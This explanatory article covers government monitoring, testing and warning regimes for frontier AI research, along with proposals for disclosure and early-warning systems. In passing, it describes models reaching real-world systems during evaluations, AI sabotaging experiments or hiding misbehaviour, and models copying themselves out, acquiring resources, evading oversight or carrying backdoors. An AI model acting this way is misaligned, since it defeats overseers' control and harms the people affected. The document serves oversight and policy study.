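# Government monitoring and warning regimes for advanced AI research, and their effects on development

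## What monitoring and warning are, and how they differ from licensing

Government monitoring of advanced AI research means that a state gathers information on what AI companies are building and what their systems can do. A monitoring regime is a standing system for doing this through reports, tests or inspections. The same government may also issue warnings, which are official statements that a capability, system or practice is dangerous, but which do not oblige anyone to act. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Britain tests leading models through its AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Neither body issues licences. Observers disagree about whether monitoring and warnings alone can make AI development safer, and about how monitoring affects research.

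### From a test result to a halt

From 10 to 13 November 2026, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. The model had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy contained no weak path for a model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model got in on all 12 attempts. One attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of model use; the median was 15.4 hours and $168. An older OpenAI model failed every time. The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, so the result does not reflect what the public can get from it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

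An agency with a result like this in hand can do several things, some much more forceful than others.

A monitoring body can record a test result without acting on it. Records matter because one score means little without others to compare it with. AISI began testing in November 2023 and had two years of results when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the first public analysis of the trends. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

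A government that monitors AI research can tell the developer what it finds, and the developer may then strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. Developers can also inform the government. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the US government.

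A government can warn defenders, the people who run or repair the systems at risk, before it warns everyone else. Defenders need a head start because news of a flaw also helps attackers. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, wrote that week that his firm had received a briefing and could not yet give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks with the official ones.

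A monitoring agency can publish a warning. AISI made the Zero Energy result public on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI had launched the model, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an accompanying warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Agencies can also warn about foreign models, as AISI and CAISI did in July when they published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on a Chinese model. A warning that binds nobody can still have large effects, some of them unintended. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings about encryption in early December unsettled markets.

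A warning can recommend a change. In April 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, was better at cyberattack than any model it had assessed before. In an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats*, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) then asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get a basic security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's alerts. In a more technical advisory on 2 December, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to list the encryption they use and replace it faster. Officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

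Some recommendations draw on existing legal duties. Six days after the ministers' letter, a director at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services that Ofcom "expects" them to follow the NCSC's advice (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). The director linked this to security duties they already had, so an operator would be unwise to treat the advice as optional. But the letter put pressure on companies that might be attacked, and Anthropic was as free to continue developing Mythos as before.

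A government can go beyond recommendations and require approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how it might do so in stages. Companies first notify the government of a large training run. Later they must submit a risk assessment with the notice, and in time a regulator must approve the run before it starts. Safety testing could change in a similar way, with companies sharing results at first and later having to pass the tests before releasing a model. The White House came close to requiring approval in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that after Mythos, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of models being released only once "proven safe", but the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework for early government access.

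The last measure is an order to halt, which Belfield proposes for training runs that break the rules, such as by starting without notice. California's bill S.B. 1047 contained a related provision on the full shutdown of models that pass certain risk thresholds. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills of California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Developers sometimes halt work themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a large training run that the company had paused, then restarted on 28 August 2026 once new safety and security requirements were in place. A voluntary pause like this is not evidence of what a government order would do.

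Under a monitoring and warning regime, an agency can at most recommend that a developer change or stop its work, whereas licensing makes the work conditional on the agency's approval. If the agency receives its information and does not respond, a developer under monitoring can carry on, but one under licensing has to wait. Monitoring can still be compulsory. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours, and this is monitoring because no work has to stop while an official reads the report. Advance notice is harder to classify. A rule that requires 30 days' notice but lets the developer start on day 31 regardless delays work without making it depend on anyone's consent. If the agency can extend the 30 days at will, the rule is effectively a licensing requirement.

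To get a licence, a developer must justify the work before starting it, whereas an agency that issues a halt order must justify stopping work already under way. Neither is a form of monitoring or warning, and evidence about their effects does not carry over. If a ban drives researchers out of a field, for example, we can infer little about how a reporting requirement would affect it.

### The basic terms

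A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The group is small. Belfield wrote in 2024 that rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

Laws often identify these companies by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Even specialists can mistake this total for a speed, as CSIS does when it describes the figure as operations "per second". Belfield puts GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as many, and reports that 10²⁶ had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Governments use compute as a proxy for capability, their main concern, because compute is known in advance, whereas a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it.

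A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially in cyberattack, biology or AI research. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one such test. AISI first gave the model separate puzzles, each with a hidden "flag" to retrieve from a target system. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

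Such numbers can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. "The Last Ones" may overstate the danger because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. It may also understate the danger, because performance was still rising when the model reached AISI's limit on its computing budget. Tests also cover some skills better than others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that there were good tests of exploiting a known flaw but none, at the top of the range, of finding flaws in source code, which is arguably the skill a government would most want to know about early.

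Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. An incident report is a developer's notice to an authority that a model or its security has failed in a specified way. A model can do harm without being released, so internal deployment can also lead to incident reports. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. A regime that covered only released products could miss events like these.

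### Why research is harder to watch than products

An inspector can wait for a product's release date, then buy the product and take it apart. Research has no release date, so testers see only the state it is in when they arrive. AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its launch. OpenAI had already trained the model by then, and the test did not cover anything its staff had learned or done with earlier versions.

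Much of the work is also secret, sometimes for good reason. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods and exact dates of their cryptographic discoveries, and they consulted the government closely on what to disclose. Publishing the methods could help attackers, but the secrecy makes the arrangement harder to judge. The companies say that they told the government "promptly", but without the dates, outsiders can't work out how long that took. It is also unclear how the government would have learned of the weaknesses if the companies had kept quiet.

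New ideas are the hardest part of AI research to monitor. Belfield's case for oversight rests on the size of AI training runs. He estimates that by 2030 the largest run might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be impossible to hide. He concedes that the case weakens if algorithms improve a great deal or if developers learn to spread training over many sites. For example, suppose a model needs 2×10²⁶ operations, twice the usual legal threshold. If a researcher finds a method that is ten times more efficient, the same model needs 2×10²⁵ operations and falls below the threshold. The method itself may be a page of mathematics, which uses no noticeable electricity and which someone can memorize and take elsewhere.

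### Chilling effect and redirection

Critics of monitoring often say that it will have a chilling effect, but the term is too broad. CSIS, for example, uses it for what the US federal government fears from AI regulation in general. Here, a chilling effect means a fall in lawful work because people fear scrutiny or sanction. This excludes research stopped by a ban and the ordinary burden of filling in forms. Redirection means that work moves to another topic, method, place, owner or level of secrecy, whether or not the total amount of work falls.

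Suppose a government requires reports on research into AI-driven cyberattacks, and a year later ten of a laboratory's forty researchers in the field have stopped publishing on it. If they dropped the subject because they did not want officials reading their notes, that would be a chilling effect, and defenders would lose whatever the ten would have found. They might instead have moved to a foreign subsidiary, or continued the work and kept the results to themselves. This would be redirection, which leaves the risk in place and the government knowing less about it. A count of published papers would not distinguish between these cases.

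A government may welcome redirection if it moves researchers from attack to defence. Research can also shift between countries without any researcher moving, if one country's laboratories slow down and another's do not. Anthropic and OpenAI raise a similar concern in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

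### The missing comparison

Measuring a monitoring regime's effect on research would require observing the same laboratories over the same months without the regime, which is impossible. Every estimate therefore relies on a substitute for that comparison, and the substitutes available for AI are poor.

Observers disagree about the trend in AI progress, so projecting it forward and checking whether actual progress falls short is an unreliable way to tell whether monitoring has slowed research. Meserole (2026), in testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described the latest models' gains as in line with long-term trends and cited a forecast from early 2025 in support. Two months earlier, Kendall and Jarvis had reported AISI's assessment that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, where they had previously doubled every eight. Doubling every eight months gives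 nearly a threefold gain in a year, while doubling every four months gives an eightfold one. If monitoring had cut an eightfold gain to a fourfold one, anyone comparing the result with the older trend would wrongly conclude that monitoring had sped research up.

Comparing laboratories with one another helps little more. SecureWorld reported that by May 2026 every major US frontier developer had agreed to CAISI's testing before release, which leaves no American comparison group. Chinese developers differ from American ones in too many other ways, and the Kimi K3 assessment shows that their models undergo Western testing too. The timing also makes the effects of monitoring hard to isolate. The US government began pursuing early access seriously because Mythos had alarmed it, so closer monitoring coincided with a jump in capability and new precautions by the companies. If OpenAI's output had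 dipped that summer, its own paused training run would have explained the drop as well as government monitoring would.

The effect of a warning is also hard to determine. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* reported that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could get past existing cyber defences within months. Martin found in September that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. The warning may have prompted the fixes, which may have prevented attacks. It is just as possible that companies were using AI to find their own flaws and would have fixed them anyway, or that the danger was less close than the agencies thought.

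### Four views and what divides them

Because there is so little direct evidence, people rely on their own expectations and have taken four different positions. Some hold that governments should measure first and make binding rules only where the measurements show a need. Others care more about speed than about future rules, and want a warning system that sends findings directly to people who can act on them. A third group argues that monitoring is of little use unless the government can also stop development when it sees something alarming. Their opponents answer that monitoring burdens research even when the government has no power to stop development.

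Each position depends on disputed facts. Measuring first makes sense only if governments can learn enough about research without requiring permission for it. A warning system works only if people change what they do when no law compels them. The objection that monitoring burdens research depends on whether monitoring reduces the work, moves it elsewhere or does neither. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August. Anyone who supports an arrangement like this because it is voluntary has to consider whether it will stay voluntary.

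## The case for measuring first and regulating on evidence

Supporters of measuring first think governments know too little about AI to regulate it well. They want governments to collect facts about AI research and systems now, and to make binding rules later, where the facts show a need. They worry that a government that legislates without this information, usually after a shock, will miss the real danger or burden harmless work.

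Some earlier proposals would have given officials power over research before anyone knew how to measure it. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed ideas for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. One idea was to set up boards, modeled on those that oversee medical and social research at universities, to examine projects that might lead to AGI. A board could supervise these projects, limit their funding or ban them. A board that can ban projects is a licensing authority, and it needs a way to tell which projects are dangerous. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) warns that this could be difficult, and that a board might also miss secret projects and have no say over work abroad.

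In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark, of Anthropic, proposed that governments track AI continuously, much as they track inflation or road traffic, instead of calling in experts whenever something surprised them. Their proposal addressed governments' lack of knowledge about AI and did not include a power to ban.

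### The 2021 proposal

Under this plan, officials first decide what they need to know, such as how well a system does a task or which fields of research are advancing fastest. They then look for an existing measure, and if there is none, they pay researchers to create one. They repeat the measurement to track changes and compare trends. If AI for cyberattack were improving faster than AI for cyber defence, a government could put more money into defence without passing a law.

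Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test AI systems already on the market for bias, unreliability and dangerous uses. Their precedent was Gender Shades, a 2018 project which found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. IBM changed its system in response. A year later NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. The proposal called for continued testing because developers keep updating their products, which soon makes a single test out of date.

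To follow research, officials would count papers by subject and track scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. They would also estimate the compute, data and money each field was using. Officials could use these figures to guess what companies will sell a few years later. Researchers had worked on computer vision for well over a decade before face recognition became a political problem, so a government that had followed the papers could have funded work on bias before the products spread.

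Governments could hire universities or companies for the technical work, but they would set the goals and keep the core data and tools. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that the private sector would otherwise pay for measurements that suited its own interests. By doing the work in-house, governments would also gain staff who understood AI, and Whittlestone and Clark thought this benefit might outweigh the data.

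Officials could use the results to check whether products complied with the law, compare their country's research with that of others, and decide what to fund. They could publish rankings, like the Energy Star ratings for efficient appliances, so that companies would compete on fairness or safety. Common measures would help auditors assess systems consistently, and a sudden jump in some field could serve as an early warning.

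Whittlestone and Clark suggested eight pilot projects. Three bore on research:

- analysing publications to see where a country leads or lags;
- holding competitions to measure progress on problems such as finding flaws in vision systems;
- tracking who controls the talent, computing power and data that AI depends on.

The other five pilots concerned products and the economy. Governments would review whom AI datasets represent, pay for better tests in commercially important fields, keep a national record of harms, and measure AI use by sector and type of task. Each pilot deliberately addressed a question that policymakers already had, because a new measurement body could easily produce numbers that no part of government needed.

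The plan relied mostly on public information. Governments would study what the public could buy or download. They would not seek access to companies' internal work, although companies might share confidential warnings about security threats.

### Who collects, who sees and who may speak

Public information soon became scarcer. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training compute and details of its data, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) reviewed the outside groups that tracked AI and found that they had trouble getting information that developers kept secret. Epoch AI's database, for instance, depended on what developers chose to publish, so it missed unreleased models. Later proposals therefore have governments ask companies for information that outsiders can't get.

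Proposals differ over who should collect the information. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted regulators to collect it in their own fields, because a medicines regulator can interpret data on diagnostic software better than a central office can. A central body would deal directly with the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products run. Companies could first share information voluntarily, perhaps in exchange for advice on regulation. If they withheld it, the government could legally require disclosure for the riskier systems. The institute also wanted the government to immediately request notice of large training runs.

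Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary reporting scheme in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a June 2023 blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Developers would send a government office a report on each major training run, ideally at least a month before it began, and update the report during training and around the model's release. It would cover the amount of compute, the type and location of the chips, and the results of all tests for dangerous capabilities. They argued that early access to a finished model was no substitute, because a company may run tests that the government cannot, and a report would let officials learn about a model before the company trained it. They thought a policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot.

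Mulani and Whittlestone kept the scheme voluntary partly because compulsory or duplicate requests might lead companies to share less information, and of lower quality. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that the companies willing to cooperate with a voluntary scheme may not be typical. There are so few frontier developers that if even one refused, a government could miss much of what it most wants to know.

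The details of a training run could help a rival or a criminal, so someone has to decide who sees them. Mulani and Whittlestone would let only a small, trusted team read the full reports, under sharing rules that officials and companies had worked out together. The team would pass its recommendations to regulators and security officials. Mulani and Whittlestone also suggested that companies might be promised some protection from liability, so that none would avoid a test for fear of what it might reveal. Because the full reports would stay secret, outsiders could not check whether the team had interpreted the evidence correctly. The Ada Lovelace Institute favoured publishing more. It proposed a public record of AI failures and perhaps published totals of compute use, and it argued that an elected government has the legitimacy to decide which information is too hazardous to release.

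International bodies can speak more freely but have less access to information. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, proposes a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate science for governments. The observatory would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most influential AI systems, gather research on AI's effects on jobs, schools, media and health, and publish an annual report with forecasts two to three years ahead. To win the trust of rival countries, it would stick to facts and leave policy to governments. The plan includes incentives for whistleblowers but no way to make companies answer questions.

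The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, already does part of this job. The 2025 edition drew on 96 independent experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The experts' role is only advisory. They also recorded their disagreements, such as whether AI would advance slowly or extremely fast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used the report as its main account of AI's capabilities and risks, so an advisory report can influence policy by saving others the work of establishing the facts.

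In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) urged the US Congress in October to create a study commission, with six months to produce its first report. Baird, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, would include legislators, former officials, independent experts, public interest groups and AI developers. The commission would consider what the federal government should do, what duties companies should have, how companies, agencies and allies should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent. Unlike the observatory, it would recommend policy, and some of its members would come from the companies that the policy would regulate.

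### Trust but verify

California's governor commissioned a study in September 2024, the same month he vetoed S.B. 1047. Bommasani and colleagues delivered it in June 2025. They backed no particular bill and summed up their principles as "trust but verify".

Developers know their models better than anyone else, so the first task is to get them to disclose what they know. A 2024 index of 14 major developers' openness gave them average scores of 31% for information on how they reduce risks and 15% for information on what happens once people use their models. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to disclose more about their data, safety, security and testing. Where publication would be risky, a company could show the details only to a government agency or an approved auditor.

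Disclosure is not enough when a company has reasons to mislead. By the late 1960s the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, had received a report it commissioned that linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. ExxonMobil's researchers later made projections of global warming that proved 63% to 83% accurate, while the company told the public such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence in time. For AI, they recommend outside testing, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harm after release. Outside testers also need legal protection, because some developers' terms of service let them ban researchers who expose flaws.

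Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and lessons from history as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. People can know that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. So a government can regulate on evidence without waiting for a disaster. It still faces a problem that the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may turn out to be useless, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to act. Bommasani and colleagues propose early rules that produce information, so that a state can require disclosure now and decide later whether to restrict anything. This goes well beyond the 2021 plan, which asked companies for almost nothing.

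### Measuring research as well as products

Many of the proposed measures track products more than research. Stein and colleagues, for example, suggest that governments ask how many people use a model, in which industries and regions, and how often the service fails. A developer could use a model to speed up its own research for months without affecting any of these numbers.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has. Automation could speed up progress while leaving fewer people to check the work. Some of the measures come from ordinary company records, such as the number of researchers and how a company divides its compute between activities. Others would take more effort. Companies would track how researchers spend their time, list what AI systems may do without human approval,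 and survey staff on AI's part in major decisions, such as whether to start a training run. They would also count the times an AI system sabotaged an experiment or hid its misbehaviour.

One of the simpler measures is the capital share, the part of all research spending that goes on compute. A developer that spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, mostly salaries, has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute spending the next year and keeps other spending the same, the share rises to 86%. The rise could mean that AI is doing work that new staff would otherwise have done, or only that the developer trained a bigger model. Chan and colleagues therefore advise reading several measures together. There would be more reason to worry if AI were playing a larger part in major decisions while reviewers were finding more faults in its work.

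Measuring how much compute a developer needs to reach a given test score could also reveal new ideas, which are hard to monitor directly. If that amount halves in a year, the developer's efficiency has doubled, probably because someone has found a better method or better data. Officials would learn that there had been an advance without learning the secret behind it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect trade secrets, but they can hide the company that matters most. Suppose AI plays a leading part in half of major research decisions at four companies and in 95% at a fifth. The average would be 59%, which would not reveal that one company had almost stopped relying on human judgement.

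According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic already reports some measures of this kind, including AI's role in its development work and its own ability to oversee AI agents. The paper notes that nobody knows what level of these measures would indicate too much risk. Some measures, such as a count of the faults that reviewers missed, also reveal a problem only after it has happened.

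### Is information worth having before there is a rule?

The case for measuring first depends on the claim that information is useful before anyone knows which rule it will support. Britain's experience partly supports this. No rule depended on AISI's test results, but AISI could tell from its records how far Mythos stood out, and ministers could then warn businesses. However, measurement did not prevent the kind of alarm that Whittlestone and Clark had hoped to avoid. The United States already had CAISI when Mythos pushed the White House close to licensing.

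In decision theory, information has value if it could change what someone does. Suppose a government estimates a one-in-five chance that a new kind of model will cause £100 billion of harm, which a rule costing £10 billion would prevent. If it must decide at once, it should adopt the rule, because the expected harm without the rule is £20 billion. If a perfect study could settle the question immediately, the government would need the rule only one time in five, at an expected cost of £2 billion, so the study would be worth £8 billion. It would be worth nothing to a government that would ignore the answer. The harm from delay can also outweigh the gain. If £50 billion of the harm would occur before the study ended, studying first would have an expected cost of £12 billion, more than the cost of adopting the rule immediately.

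Critics fear that waiting for evidence will delay regulation and that governments will do little once they have it, and they can point to tobacco. Researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. Cigarette companies responded by supporting organisations that called for more studies, and one executive said that "doubt is our product". The US Surgeon General formally confirmed the link in 1964. The first federal regulation came two years later and required a single, mildly worded warning sentence on each packet.

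Bommasani and colleagues use this history, in which the companies hid their own research, to argue for transparency, though they do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives. Yet the history is awkward for anyone who puts measurement first, because good evidence had been public for about a decade before regulators acted on it, and then they did very little. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone does not make anyone accountable. Some scholars call the danger "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of change. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues say companies should disclose to the public as well as to officials, so that journalists and researchers can press for action, and governments should plan in advance how they will use what they learn.

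A deadline also helps. Baird recalls that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a task force at the Markle Foundation, which she led, took six months to work out how US intelligence agencies should share information. Agencies began to adopt its ideas before the official 9/11 Commission finished. She also wants the government to start safety reviews and place independent reviewers inside AI companies while her proposed commission is still working. In 2001, though, everyone agreed that a disaster had happened, whereas a commission on AI would have to settle how serious the danger is as well as what to do about it.

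A government could go further and announce which findings would lead to which actions. Tobacco companies could always ask for another study because no one had fixed how much evidence would be enough. The measures of automated research have the same weakness because they have no thresholds. Supporters of measuring first may object that it is too early to set thresholds, since good ones depend on the data they want to collect. Bommasani and colleagues offer a way around this problem in their advice on which companies a rule should cover. They suggest setting an imperfect threshold now and changing the number, or the measure itself, as the technology develops.

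## The case for a warning system that sends findings to those who can act

Officials can measure AI well and still respond too late, because the people who discover a danger often can't reduce it themselves. If a tester at an AI company finds that a model can break into the software that runs power stations, the engineers who can fix that software may not learn of the problem until someone attacks the stations. A warning system is meant to get the finding to those engineers sooner.

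### Finders, coordinators and defenders

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a system for reporting dual-use capabilities. These make a model a serious threat to security or public safety but may also help to protect people. The system has three roles. Finders, who may be company staff, hired testers, government evaluators or independent researchers, discover the capability. A coordinator, ideally a government office, receives their reports, sorts them by urgency and passes them to defenders, who then act. A defender could be an agency that protects infrastructure, a developer that can restrict its own model, or a company that makes DNA to order and can refuse a suspicious customer.

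O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, developed the same design in detail after interviewing 66 experts. They based it loosely on the cybersecurity practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it.

In one of their scenarios, a developer tests a model partway through training and finds it has become much better at exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tightens security around the model and reports the finding to the coordinator, which sends the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead US agency on cyber threats to infrastructure. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and takes it to the National Security Council, which advises the president. Federal agencies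 then work with the developer, using the model to find flaws in American infrastructure so that operators can repair them. A year later, a hostile state builds a model of similar ability and attacks, with little effect.

The scenario's good outcome depends on that year. O'Brien and colleagues name two conditions that give defenders time: attackers do not know that the capability exists, and they do not have a model with that capability. A leak or a careless post can end the first condition, and theft, an open release or a rival's training run can end the second. US policymakers in the scenario also impose security requirements on developers to prevent theft, so even in an example written by its supporters, the warning is not enough on its own.

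Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need only 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies at first. Congress would require reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each report would cover the developer's tests and safeguards, and the amount and location of its compute. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing model. Although reporting would be compulsory, the plan is a monitoring regime because it does not restrict what companies may do.

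O'Brien and colleagues suggest sorting the reports by adapting a scheme that CISA uses for software flaws, with categories such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". The people using it would have to agree on what the words mean. Otherwise, one official might call a capability a "high" danger if it could be expected to cause 10 deaths, while another might reserve the word for 1,000.

Getting people and companies to report findings at all may be harder. Companies fear that the government will leak their secrets or penalise them for what they disclose. Many employees and contractors have signed nondisclosure agreements. Even testing can be illegal, since someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets may commit a crime by receiving them. An independent researcher who doesn't know whom to tell may publish the finding online. Both proposals would therefore legally protect whistleblowers and companies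 that report. Kraprayoon and colleagues would also exempt some reports from freedom-of-information requests.

A system like this works best when a capability appears suddenly. Kraprayoon and colleagues compare it to a fire alarm. Some experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues worried that danger could build in small steps, none large enough to trigger a warning. An opinion article in the Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, proposes a weekly council at which technical leaders from AI companies and US intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. The council could notice weak signals that no single report would convey. It would also give the largest companies a weekly chance to influence which dangers officials took seriously.

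The United States had part of such a system in 2024. An executive order required developers to report test results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, but the bureau had no mandate to coordinate a response. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government planned another reporting channel in October 2026.

### Borrowing from bank regulation

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) combines the finder-coordinator-defender model with safeguards copied from banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concentrated on the health of individual banks and paid too little attention to the risks that banks shared. The international rules that followed, Basel III, make banks hold more capital against losses when their assets are riskier, and regulators can raise the requirement during a credit boom. Mehta sees a similar gap in AI, where companies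 and governments review models one at a time, although a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's.

Mehta's system covers internal deployment, because developers usually have their most capable models in use internally before they release them, and few rules apply there. Finders would submit four kinds of report:

- dual-use capabilities in cyberattack, biology, chemistry or persuasion;
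- signs of autonomy or loss of control, such as a model copying itself out of the developer's systems, acquiring resources or avoiding oversight;
- security compromises, such as the theft of a model, an attack through a supplier, or sabotage by an employee;
- failures of alignment, meaning that a model does not reliably pursue the goals its developer intended, for example because it has a hidden backdoor.

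The coordinator would sort the reports by how far the harm could spread, whether a compromise is confirmed or only possible, and whether similar problems have appeared at several companies. This last check is the main reason to have a central office. If the same way of defeating safeguards works at two companies within a reporting period, the coordinator would see both cases and could recognize that the companies may share a weak component or supplier, which neither could tell from its own case alone.

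Reports would then go to one of four working groups, covering cyber threats, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and model theft or sabotage. Each group would agree in advance on how to respond, for example by cutting a model off from the network or revoking access to it, and on when to involve the National Security Council. Members would be government evaluators, outside experts and company staff serving in rotation, who would step aside from cases involving their own employer.

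Mehta also proposes three measures of how much caution a model needs. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how far the damage could spread if the model misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system yet seen in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, also on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most widely deployed model.

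Mehta applies the formula to an imaginary research agent with a C of 3×10²⁶ operations, an autonomy (A) of 0.70 and a reach (R) of 0.15. Their product is about 3.2×10²⁵. But because the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, Mehta uses the highest plausible values for autonomy and reach, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to 6.4×10²⁵, above the threshold of 5×10²⁵ for the strictest tier, so a developer can get lighter treatment by disclosing more.

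Because A and R are relative, a model's score can fall even if the model hasn't changed. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, the agent's A would drop from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve, even though the industry had become more dangerous. Mehta would partly offset this by tightening requirements for everyone when capabilities advance quickly.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much effort experts have put into making the model misbehave:

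CRTH = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

The letter i stands for each testing team in turn, and Σ means adding up the results for all the teams. For each team, h is the number of hours it spent, ι (iota) is its independence from the developer, up to a maximum of 1, and α (alpha) is its access to the model. Access scores 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to train the model further, 0.4 for use of the API (the interface for outside programs) with raised usage limits, and 0.2 for ordinary "black-box" access, which only lets the team send inputs and read outputs.

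Suppose three teams test a model:

| Team | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly independent, full access | 400 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Independent, elevated API access | 300 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 120 |
| Independent, black-box access | 500 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Total | 1,200 | | | 420 |

Only 420 of the 1,200 hours count. Without any extra testing, the developer could raise the score to 1,000 by giving both independent teams full access. That is the minimum in Mehta's example for models in the strictest tier. This is a useful incentive because outside testers often get less access than a company's own staff. But hours are a crude measure of testing. A team that finds a serious flaw in ten hours adds less to the score than a team that finds nothing in a hundred. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model is not always safer, and treats a low score as a sign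 of uncertainty.

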